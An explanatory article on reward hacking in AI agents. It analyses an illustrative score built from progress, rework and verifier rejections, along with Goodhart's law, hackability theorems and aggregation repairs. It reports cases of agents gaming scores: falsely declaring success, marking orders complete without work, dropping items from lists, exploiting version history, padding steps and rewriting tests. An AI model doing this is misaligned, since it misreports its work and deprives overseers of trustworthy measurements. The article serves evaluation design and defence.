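# How agents game scores built from progress, rework and verifier signals

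## Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database, and uses the results to choose its next action. Developers score agents to compare them, to decide whether a change to an agent helped, and to train the underlying models. Careful expert review is slow and expensive, so many scores rely on quantities that software can count, such as how many items on a task list the agent completed, how often it revised its own work, and how many automatic checks the result failed. Any of these counts can improve while the work stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call exploiting this mismatch reward hacking, specification gaming or gaming.

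### What a run shows and what it hides

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, or one attempt at a task, from its outcome. The transcript is every message, tool call and intermediate result, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. The two can differ, as when an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, 39 sessions ended with the agent declaring success even though its design had clearly missed the required survival rate, in some cases reaching about 50% when the scenario required 75%.

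Checking the outcome gets rid of false claims like these, but it rarely measures the target, which is what the evaluator wants from the agent. For a coding agent, the target might be a correct change that other engineers can maintain, and no query can measure maintainability. Recorded observations can also leave out relevant state, as *VeriCUA* (2026) points out for agents that operate graphical interfaces. And a check may cover only part of the job. In 192 retail customer-service runs that *AgentEval* (2026) examined, ten met the narrower goal of processing a return correctly but failed the full task. In one of them, the agent returned a thermostat as asked but didn't change a second order that the customer also wanted changed.

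Evaluators therefore fall back on signals, quantities that they can observe during or after a run and treat as evidence about the target.

Task progress is the share of a task's parts that the record shows as complete. It lets an evaluator distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that got nowhere. In *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of game-playing agents, overall success rates ranged from 12.4% to 21.2%, so a pass-or-fail score would have discarded most of the information. The benchmark's progress measure keeps the furthest point the agent reached, even if the agent later lost that progress. This is reasonable for diagnosis but somewhat less suitable for evaluating a finished product.

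Rework is the share of an agent's work that revises or undoes its own earlier work. Evaluators treat a high share as a sign of poor planning and wasted effort. Published scores seldom use this exact measure, but *AgentLens* (2026) uses a similar one, scoring coding agents partly on how steadily they move forward and penalizing blind retries. Rework is the most ambiguous of these signals because it also includes useful corrections, such as when an agent rereads its code and fixes a bug.

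A verifier is a test, rule or model that accepts or rejects the agent's output. Its rejections are evidence of defects, and the quality of that evidence depends on what the verifier examines. *Argo-Bench* (2026) contains a task in which the agent must cut $9.6 million from a company's bonus payments. Plans by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met the budget, so a verifier that checked only the budget would have accepted both. Under the benchmark's simulator, however, GPT-6 Astra's plan would have lost the company $86,281, while Claude Opus 5.5's would have saved it about $3.09 million.

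### The illustrative score S

A proxy score is a single number that an evaluator computes from signals and uses in place of the target. One such score will serve as the running example:

S = 0.5P − 0.2R − 0.3V

P is task progress, R is rework, and V is the fraction of verifiers that reject the result. All three lie between 0 and 1, so S lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The formula is an illustration made for this text. Its weights don't come from an experiment, and nothing later depends on whether they are good.

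Weighted scores are common. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated marketplace, scores a run as the weighted mean of its checks, and *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, reports the passed checks' share of the total weight. Anthropic says an evaluator can require a weighted total to reach a threshold, require every grader to pass, or mix the two. The aggregation rule, which turns several signals into one number, can change a result greatly. *Messier* (2026) applied different rules to existing verifier results from HarveyAI-Lab, one of the benchmarks in its corpus. When every verifier had to accept, 0.17% of runs succeeded, while the mean verifier score over the same runs was 29.27%. The agents' ranking was nearly the same under both rules, with a rank correlation of 0.975, but the averaged score was computed after the runs, so no agent could have optimized for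 it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law describes what happens when somebody aims at a score. It goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Campbell's law, which arguably came earlier, makes a similar claim about social statistics, that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, in all of which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Below, "optimisation pressure" means how strongly training, selection or an agent's own search favours higher proxy scores.

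In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest proxy value also selects for noise. Task progress is noisy in this way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 19.3% of runs exhausted their budget before producing a score, and that on every task a substantial share of configurations finished on some runs but not others because of run-to-run variation alone. A developer who tries fifty configurations and keeps the one with the highest P has probably kept a lucky one. If quality and noise follow normal distributions with the same variance, half of any lead over the average is expected to be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

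The *extremal* variant concerns relationships that hold over the ordinary range and fail outside it. Suppose that, among typical runs, agents with less rework planned better and produced better code. Pushing R to zero brings in agents that submit the first draft unread, so low rework at that extreme indicates neglect, which the data from typical runs would not have revealed.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy but the goal doesn't change with it, because the proxy was correlated with the goal without causing it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The same problem arises with verifiers if careful agents write both correct code and thorough comments, and a language model acting as verifier accepts well-commented code more readily. Telling agents to comment everything will then lower V without fixing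 any bugs.

In the *adversarial* variant, another party with its own goals changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The agent under evaluation can be that party, for instance when it rewrites a test to accept a broken program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups test rewriting with other exploits in which a model alters the medium of oversight. The agent need not be malicious. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a rich enough space of strategies will contain some that act adversarially, and a search that favours high scores may land on one.

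Demski and Garrabrant also expect the variants to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation power increases. A score that has held up under mild selection may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form in which it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues optimised proxy rewards in many small simulated environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They generated the proxies at random, so the percentage is weak evidence about scores that people design for agents, but it is evidence against the idea that optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually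 lower the true reward.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply an exact definition. Write π and π′ for two policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and write J₁ and J₂ for the average reward that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable if some π and π′ exist, among the policies under consideration, with

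J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Put less formally, a proxy is hackable when it and the target rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it omits the kitchen but never scores a worse result above a better one, so a proxy can leave out something the owner values without being hackable.

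It is easy to construct a case where S ranks a worse result above a better one. Suppose one coding agent finishes every item in a single pass but leaves a security hole that no verifier checks for. Another finishes the same items, notices the hole and rewrites part of its code to close it. The two tie on P and V, but S ranks the insecure code first because the second agent has a higher R.

The definition is deliberately strict. A score is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not any training process would move from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues wanted to assume nothing about the path optimisation takes, because it is so hard to predict. Calling a score hackable therefore means that agents could game it, without estimating how often they will. Whether a useful score can avoid every reversal depends on which policies the agent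 could adopt.

### How pressure reaches a score

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways an imperfect score shapes what an AI system does.

One is training, in which a developer uses the score as a reward and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A trick that the original model would almost never have produced can become a habit that persists in every later task.

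In selection, the developer runs the agent n times and keeps the run with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. If each run has a 1% chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one of a hundred runs finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the exploit scores highest, the developer then keeps that run. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy gives the highest score to a nearly worthless output that the model produces 0.5% of the time. A little selection helps in this example, as the true quality of the selected output rises from about 0.31 to about 0.68, but as n grows further it falls towards 0.10. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

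The remaining route is through persistent prompts, which are instructions, worked examples or stored notes that the agent reads again on each new task. A program revises the text and keeps whichever version scores best. In one production case that Wahi cites, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judging model scored higher, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

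Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on such loops, describes one that revised the judge's own prompt. The score was how closely the judge's ratings of code matched reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimising program replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for each one. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the average than the judge's real ratings had been. Every component worked as specified, and the loop promoted the prompt that had no rubric.

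Even if a developer takes none of these routes and uses S only to fill in a results table, the agent can still game it, because an agent searches for ways to finish while it works. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reconcile orders with delivery records. The agent saw a score, the fraction of orders on its own list that it had marked complete, and its tools let it drop orders from the list or mark them complete without doing the work. Nobody prompted it to cheat. It used one of these shortcuts in 14 of 60 runs, and in 12 of those the shortcut raised the score. The model was weak (it solved two of ten clean versions of the task), so some of this may have been confusion. Anthropic reports something similar from more capable models. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

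### Gaming, honest failure and measurement error

A high score on poor work does not prove gaming. Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted runs on a task with six orders. Each run has a perfect visible score but true progress of one half.

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, with two wrong quantities and one missing piece of evidence | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
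| Reconciled three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reconciled three orders and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column separates them. Kezendirane replays the run, reverses only the suspect move in the final state (for example, by restoring the dropped orders or clearing the unsupported completion marks) and recomputes the score. If the score falls, the move had inflated it. The first agent made mistakes, so there is no such move to reverse. The test identifies behaviour but cannot reveal intent, which suits a definition of gaming that covers any exploitation of the difference between score and target, deliberate or not.

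Measurement error is a fault in the signal itself, and it often lowers the agent's score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that computes the right values but scores zero because it saves them as result.csv when the grader expects results.csv. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected the grading and the task descriptions and moved to a less restrictive software setup. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. Missing evidence can also produce failing verdicts. When *AgentEval* withheld required fields from copies of its 192 runs, the basic checker marked every copy as failed, although the agents' behaviour had not changed. A score like S would count each of those verdicts in V as if the verifier had found a defect.

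Low progress can mislead in the same direction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies vague instructions to delete things, where an agent may sensibly stop and ask which branch the user means. P counts the task as unfinished when the agent stops to ask, but a completion count marks it as done if the agent force-deletes a protected branch.

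## Worked example: averaging and weighting verifier signals

In this example, a coding task has three verifiers. The security verifier scans for vulnerabilities, the test verifier runs the project's test suite, and the style verifier checks formatting and naming. If one verifier rejects the work, V is 1/3.

Two agents attempt the task. The careful agent completes 80% of the items, and 30% of its work is revising its own earlier code. All three verifiers accept the result. The hasty agent completes every item in a single pass and leaves a vulnerability, so the security verifier rejects its change.

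Careful run: S = 0.5(0.8) − 0.2(0.3) − 0.3(0) = 0.34

Hasty run: S = 0.5(1) − 0.2(0) − 0.3(1/3) = 0.40

The insecure change scores higher by 0.06. In the earlier example of a security hole, no verifier checked for the fault. Here a verifier found the fault and correctly rejected the change, but the rejection lowered the agent's score by less than rushing raised it.

### When a rejection is worth taking

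With K verifiers, one rejection raises V by 1/K and therefore costs 0.3/K. Write G for what the hasty run gains on the other two signals. It completes 0.2 more of the task and does 0.3 less rework, so

G = 0.5(0.2) + 0.2(0.3) = 0.16.

The hasty run scores higher despite the rejection whenever 0.3/K < G. With one verifier, the penalty is 0.30 and the careful run wins, 0.34 to 0.20. With two, the penalty falls to 0.15 and the hasty run wins, 0.35 to 0.34. Its lead grows with each additional verifier, and a large enough panel lets it win despite several rejections. With ten verifiers, five could reject the hasty run and it would still score 0.35.

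An evaluator who adds verifiers to be stricter therefore reduces the penalty for each failure. Going from three verifiers to ten cuts the penalty for a security hole from 0.10 to 0.03. Some real panels are much larger. In the *Messier* corpus, HarveyAI-Lab has 60,187 verifiers for 1,000 tasks, or about 60 per task. HarveyAI-Lab doesn't have this problem because it requires every verifier to accept. Under S, though, a single rejection out of 60 would lower the score by 0.005, which one extra percentage point of task progress would cancel.

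Raising the weight on V helps only until the panel grows again. For one rejection to lower the score by more than 0.16, the weight must exceed 0.16K, which is 0.48 for three verifiers and 9.6 for sixty.

Decision theorists call a rule like S compensatory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another under such a rule, whereas under a non-compensatory rule, poor performance on a critical criterion limits the whole result. Rubric-based rewards that add up separate criteria are also compensatory. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones.

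### Why the order of averaging and weighting seldom matters

It is tempting to blame the averaging step, on the grounds that S mixes the verdicts together before it applies a weight. For a fixed set of verifiers that diagnosis is wrong. Let vᵢ be 1 if verifier i rejects and 0 if it accepts. Then

0.3V = 0.3 × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K)/K = (0.3/K)v₁ + (0.3/K)v₂ + … + (0.3/K)v_K.

The left side averages the verdicts and then applies one weight, while the right side gives each verifier its own weight of 0.3/K without averaging. The two sides are equal for every pattern of verdicts, so averaging before weighting is the same as giving every verifier equal weight. No published experiment appears to vary only the order of the two steps, and with a fixed panel such an experiment could not find a difference.

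The order matters when failures should have unequal weights, when the agent can change K, when verifiers use different scales, or when a later step in the formula is non-linear.

In the example, V scores unequal failures the same. It is 1/3 whether the security verifier rejects or the style verifier rejects over a misnamed variable. Once the evaluator has only V, no later weight can distinguish the two cases. An evaluator who thinks a vulnerability is worse has to weight the separate verdicts. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, does this with a deliberately steep scale. Within a category of criteria, one failure of the highest importance outweighs up to five failures on criteria that its finance experts rated merely important.

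### A denominator the agent can change

Agents often run verifiers themselves while they work, and it is easy to log every call. Suppose the evaluator now defines V as the fraction of verifier calls that end in rejection. The hasty agent submits its change to the security verifier once, and the verifier rejects it. The agent then makes nine calls that are bound to pass, such as style checks of nine one-line configuration files. V is now 1/10, so the penalty falls to 0.03 and S rises to 0.47, even though the agent has not fixed the vulnerability. If the original test and style calls count as well, V is 1/12 and the penalty is 0.025.

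Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the exact formula for this kind of padding. If an agent adds m items with average score a to k items with average score b, the mean changes by

m/(k + m) × (a − b).

In the example, k = 1, m = 9, a = 0 and b = 1, so V falls by 0.9. Padding helps only if the added calls reject less often than the existing ones. An agent with no rejections gains nothing from padding because its V is already zero. Padding therefore narrows the gap between runs with a known defect and runs without one.

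Shihab and colleagues tested the same mechanism on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones to solutions to maths problems, without changing the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 47.6% of solutions gained more than 10% in score, compared with only 1.9% with the RLHFlow model. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027, as the formula predicts when a model scores the added steps below the existing ones. Whether padding works therefore depends on how the verifier scores filler, which an evaluator can measure before relying on a mean. However, these were scripted edits to mathematical reasoning, and no agent was trying to raise its score.

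In Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, a model did find it. They trained a language model on maths problems with several forms of reward, one of which was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where a reward model judges k of the solution's n steps correct and y is 1 if its final verdict is favourable. Like S, this reward averages first and applies one weight to the result. The model under training chose n, and it learned to split simple operations into many small steps. The arithmetic shows why. A solution with one bad step out of five earns 0.32 from the first term, and the same solution cut into twenty steps, still with one bad one, earns 0.38. Of the four forms of reward that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the lowest test accuracy.

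One of the other forms failed in the opposite direction. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and without a further penalty the model put its whole solution into a single step to get the full reward. Both results apply to S only indirectly, because the rewards differed in more than their averaging, and because the averages were of one model's judgments of successive steps, whereas V combines separate verifiers.

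Counting calls also penalizes agents for using verifiers well. Suppose the careful agent runs the security verifier early, gets a rejection, fixes the fault and then passes all three verifiers. One of its four calls was a rejection, which lowers its score by 0.075, from 0.34 to 0.265. If the fix was part of its 30% rework, S penalizes the same fault twice. If an agent makes no calls, V is undefined. Software that records undefined values as zero would then give a complete, single-pass run the maximum score of 0.50, even though no verifier had checked it. Counting each verifier once, on the final version of the work, removes all of these problems.

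When a verifier returns no verdict, some evaluators drop the missing item and rescale the weights of the rest. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) rescales each task's weights over the dimensions that can be assessed in that record. MBABench-2.0 has 36 criteria that apply only to some tasks, and when one doesn't apply, its share of the weight goes to the remaining criteria. In one example, the share of a criterion about driving the spreadsheet from a single date rises from 2.94% to 3.21%.

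Rescaling is reasonable when the task determines which verifiers apply, but risky when the agent can influence this. If the hasty agent's code makes the security scan time out and the evaluator drops the scan, V becomes 0/2 and S becomes 0.50. If the evaluator keeps three in the denominator and counts the missing verdict as a rejection, S stays at 0.40. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, also keeps its denominator fixed, dividing by the total weight of all the criteria in a task whether or not the report meets them. Counting missing verdicts as rejections lowers honest agents' scores when infrastructure crashes, so it is better to rerun the verifier where possible.

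### Different scales and later thresholds

So far every verifier has returned 0 or 1. Many instead return a number between 0 and 1, and their scales can differ. Suppose the security verifier reports an estimated risk that seldom exceeds 0.2 even for serious holes, while the style verifier reports the share of files with a warning, which is often 0.6. If each has a weight of 0.1, a serious hole rated 0.2 lowers the score by 0.02, and style warnings in 60% of files lower it by 0.06. The style verifier then has three times the effect despite the equal weights.

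Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) ran into this problem with reward models in *Multi-Agent Verification*. Models trained on different data score on different numerical scales, so their scores can't be combined straightforwardly. They instead used language models that answer yes or no, which makes the votes easy to add up. But this discards severity, so a remotely exploitable hole and a theoretical weakness each count as one rejection. Alternatively, the evaluator can use known good and bad examples to put each verifier's scores on a common scale. Either conversion has to happen before averaging, because the separate values can't be recovered from the mean.

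Non-linear steps cause problems when applied after averaging. Evaluators sometimes ignore a minority of rejections to allow for verifier mistakes. Suppose S applies its penalty of 0.3V only when V exceeds 0.5. The hasty run has V = 1/3, so it avoids the penalty and scores 0.50, the highest value S can take. The order matters here, because applying the same threshold to each verdict before averaging would leave every 0 and 1 unchanged, and the hasty run would still score 0.40.

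An agent can also avoid a threshold penalty by padding. With two rejections among three verifiers, V is 2/3 and the penalty is 0.20. If each call counts separately, adding one that passes lowers V to exactly 0.5 and removes the penalty.

Benchmark results give some idea of how much a threshold of one half lets through. *Messier* rescored runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversational agents, and found that 80.0% succeeded if all verifiers had to accept and 98.5% if at least half did. So 18.5% of runs passed at the lower threshold even though at least one verifier objected. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the same change in threshold raised the success rate from 15.1% to 35.2%. Some of the objections may have been wrong or trivial, since the rescoring didn't measure how serious each one was.

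### Repairs compared on the same runs

The simplest fix is to replace the mean with the maximum, so that V is 1 if any verifier rejects. The hasty run then loses the full 0.30 and scores 0.20, well below the careful run's 0.34.

Another repair is to split the 0.30 weight unequally, with 0.20 for security, 0.07 for tests and 0.03 for style. The hasty run then scores 0.30 and again loses, though only by 0.04.

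A third makes security a gate, a condition that must hold before the rest of the score counts. A run that the security verifier rejects gets −0.50, the lowest value S can take. Because S can be negative, a gate that assigned zero would rank an insecure run above some secure ones, such as a run with P = 0.2 and R = 0.8, which scores −0.06.

A rule that handles one pair of runs correctly can fail on others, so the table adds two more. In one, the careful agent's work is secure and passes its tests, but the style verifier rejects it. In the other, the hasty agent's work is secure but fails its tests.

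| Rule | Careful, all accept | Hasty, security rejects | Careful, style rejects | Hasty, tests reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Separate weights | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Mean, gate on security | 0.34 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Mean, gates on security and tests | 0.34 | −0.50 | 0.24 | −0.50 |

Most evaluators would want both careful runs above both hasty ones. Only the last rule achieves that.

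The maximum penalizes a naming complaint as heavily as a vulnerability, so the secure but untidy run ranks last, 0.16 below the insecure one. It also ignores any rejection after the first, so an agent that has already failed the style check loses nothing more by failing security. The rule is still compensatory, because a large enough gain elsewhere can offset a rejection. If the careful agent had completed only half the task, it would score 0.19 and rank below the insecure run.

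Separate weights correct the security comparison, but they do so by reducing the penalty for a test rejection from 0.10 to 0.07, so the hasty run with broken tests gets the highest score in its row. The evaluator could also raise the test weight, but each weight must exceed what the agent can gain elsewhere by accepting that failure, and the evaluator has to know that amount in advance. Weights can also reflect how much an evaluator trusts a verifier. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, limits criteria judged by a language model to less than 10% of the total grade because of concerns about bias and reliability.

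The gates work here because they match the evaluator's priorities exactly. A gate on security alone would not address the failed tests. Gates also increase the incentive to fool the verifiers the evaluator relies on most, which makes a weak verifier a more attractive target. Fooling the security verifier raises the hasty run's score from 0.40 to 0.50 under the mean, but from −0.50 to 0.50 under the gate.

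ExpertCrowd-SWE uses an intermediate design that combines a weighted sum with gates that set the score to zero and "blockers" that cap it, for example at 0.60. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so zero is the lowest possible score. A similar cap on S, at 60% of the maximum, would limit any insecure run to 0.30, however much it gained elsewhere. An insecure run already below the cap, such as a very incomplete one, would lose only the ordinary weighted penalty.

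AgentPex, the tool for checking agent transcripts described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), gives critical, important and low-priority evaluators weights of 3, 2 and 1, then caps the weighted average at the lowest score from a critical evaluator. Suppose the security verifier is critical, tests are important and style is low-priority, and V is one minus the resulting acceptance score. The insecure run gets 0.20 and the untidy careful run gets 0.29, which corrects the worst error produced by taking the maximum. The run with broken tests still gets 0.40, because tests aren't ranked as critical.

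Taking the highest rejection score is the same as taking the lowest acceptance score, so experiments with minimum scores are relevant here too. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained a model on medical questions and compared using the minimum of its step scores with using their mean, with the other settings unchanged. With the mean, accuracy eventually fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's while the reward approached its maximum of 1. With the minimum, accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. Adding good steps to an answer with a bad one can raise the mean but not the minimum. This is the closest published comparison to the mean and maximum rows of the table, although again the scores are for steps in an answer and not from a panel of verifiers.

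Several results suggest that the choice of rule matters less than these examples imply. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) weights the verifier pass rate and the mean of a set of rubric scores equally, so it too averages before it weights. Using four other sets of weights changed each agent's mean by less than 1.5 points and left the three agents in the same order. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their verdicts fixed, varied only how to weight and combine them, and found no consistent improvement. It concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. The stable rankings in *Messier* also suggest that the choice of rule matters less, though they cover few agents on each benchmark.

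These findings are compatible with the worked example. A better agent is often better on every signal, in which case any sensible rule ranks it first. The rules disagree when one run makes more progress but also gets a verifier rejection. The *Messier* rescoring and the other two comparisons all recombined verdicts on finished outputs, so no agent could seek out ways to trade a rejection for progress.

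### When averaging is the better choice

Verifiers sometimes reject good runs, and the maximum and the gate both treat every rejection as correct. Suppose five verifiers each wrongly reject 10% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five accept a good run is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An any-rejection rule therefore flags 41% of good runs, and under the maximum each of those loses the full 0.30. A single false alarm would lower the careful run's score from 0.34 to 0.04 under the maximum, but only to 0.28 under the mean. A majority rule, which requires at least three rejections, would flag fewer than 1% of good runs.

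In a panel as large as HarveyAI-Lab's, giving every verifier a veto would reject too many good runs, even if each verifier were accurate. If 60 independent verifiers each wrongly rejected 1% of good runs, about 45% of good runs would receive at least one rejection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that a weighted combination can let many small gains outweigh one serious violation, while a noisy veto rejects useful work. It recommends reserving vetoes for boundaries that the organisation is unwilling to trade away.

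The kind of error a verifier makes therefore matters as much as how often it errs. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) separates over-acceptance, which credits deficient work, from over-rejection, which withholds credit from good work. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, one verifier made about 27 fewer over-acceptances and about 238 more over-rejections per pass through the test set. That might be acceptable if the verifier's score is one of several being averaged, but if the verifier were used as a gate, it would discard a lot of good work.

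Evidence supports averaging when the verifiers judge the same thing. Lifshitz and colleagues had a model produce 16 candidate answers to each question and kept the one that the most verifiers approved, with every vote weighted equally. On competition maths with Gemini 1.5 Flash, this reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for choosing the most common answer and 61.7% for using a trained reward model. With GPT-4o on the same problems, however, the reward model did better, 80.7% to 76.3%. Rahman and colleagues, whose averaged reward went so badly wrong, had more success with majority voting. They had a model check each reasoning step 16 times, and the majority verdict agreed with their own annotations on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The votes were repeated judgments of one fixed step, and the model that wrote the solution couldn't add to them.

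A statistical argument also supports weighting. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for scoring agents step by step, treats the scores as noisy readings of one underlying quantity and weights each by the evaluator's confidence. It shows that if noise falls as confidence rises, this weighting gives the least noisy unbiased estimate of any linear combination. It also offers the minimum score as an alternative for safety-critical tasks, where a single failed step disqualifies the run.

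Security, tests and style checks measure different things. Suppose only one of five verifiers can detect vulnerabilities, which it does perfectly, while the other four each reject 10% of runs at random. A majority rule flags an insecure run only if at least two of those four also reject it, which happens about 5% of the time. The rule that protected good runs from noise therefore usually overrides the only verifier with relevant evidence.

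Verifiers are interchangeable enough to average if the evaluator wouldn't care which one rejected the work. In practice, that means they examine the same property, report on the same scale and have similar error rates. Their mistakes should also be largely independent, and the agent must not be able to choose how many of them count. Five security reviewers might meet these conditions, but a security reviewer and a formatter don't, however accurate they are, because they check different properties.

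An evaluator can also average several checks of the same kind and then gate on the result. Suppose five independent security reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of secure runs and catch 70% of insecure ones. A gate that used one reviewer would reject 10% of the secure runs and admit 30% of the insecure ones. A gate that used a majority vote of all five would reject about 0.9% and admit about 16%. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

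## What the theorems establish

Two invented runs can show that a score fails, but they can't show whether other weights would have worked or how much extra verifiers help in general. Theorems can answer these questions for every agent that meets their assumptions. How well the answers apply to real agents depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the target rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They also asked when a proxy can avoid this, using a model with finitely many states and actions in which the reward depends on the state and the action. They assume that around at least one available policy, every small enough change in the action probabilities gives another available policy. Under these conditions, a proxy and a target are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies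 identically or if one of them gives every available policy the same value.

The condition is so strict because an agent that acts at random is judged by its average reward, which depends on the spacing between rewards as well as their order. Suppose a task has three possible results, with target values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. The proxy ranks the results correctly. One agent always produces the middle result, and a second produces the best result 70% of the time and the worst 30%. The second agent has a higher average target value, 0.7 to 0.5, but a lower average proxy score, 0.7 to 0.9.

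*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric proof of the same result. At any policy, the target and the proxy each increase fastest in some direction. If the two directions differ, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If they coincide everywhere, the target and the proxy rank all policies the same way.

Language models usually choose at random among likely outputs, so the theorem is relevant to agents built on them. S also fits the theorem's model, as a reward the evaluator gives at the end of a run, if the state records what happened during the run. S is therefore hackable unless its average ranks policies exactly as the target does, and no choice of the three weights is likely to achieve that. Restricting the agent to policies that already score well doesn't help, because a corollary extends the theorem to that case.

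When the set of policies is finite, Skalse and colleagues show that every target has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the target without treating them all as equal. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the target reward into its opposite, along a path that never makes all the policies equal, and stopping as soon as two policies that the target distinguishes become tied. The reward at that point ties those two policies but hasn't reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the theorem also requires that the policies' expected visits to states and actions not all lie on a single line. On a line, any two non-constant rewards either increase in the same direction and rank the policies identically, or increase in opposite directions and are hackable.

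The cleaning robot is a finite case. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable, because the most valuable room is worth less than the other two together. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two above cleaning the third, even though the third is worth more than both combined. By the same arithmetic, V alone ranks some runs wrongly if a vulnerability is worse than a failed test and a style fault combined.

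Under the less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the target than a base policy, such as typical human driving. By this definition, a hasty agent that improves on the developer's current agent isn't hacking the score, even if a careful agent would have been better.

### Effort and unmeasured quality

Economists have studied the related question of where an agent will put its effort when only some of its work counts. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that when an employee has several tasks, incentives draw effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI agents.

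In their version, quality has N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers K. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns in each. The evaluator gives dimension i a true weight of wᵢ, while the agent behaves as if its weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here rᵢ is the weight in the proxy score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than what the evaluator really wants, drives the agent's behaviour.

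Wang and Huang prove that every uncovered dimension gets no more effort than the evaluator would have chosen, and strictly less if every dimension gets some effort. The overall result is also worse than it could have been. The proof relies on uncovered dimensions having the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight. If one of them got more effort than the evaluator wanted, every other dimension would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

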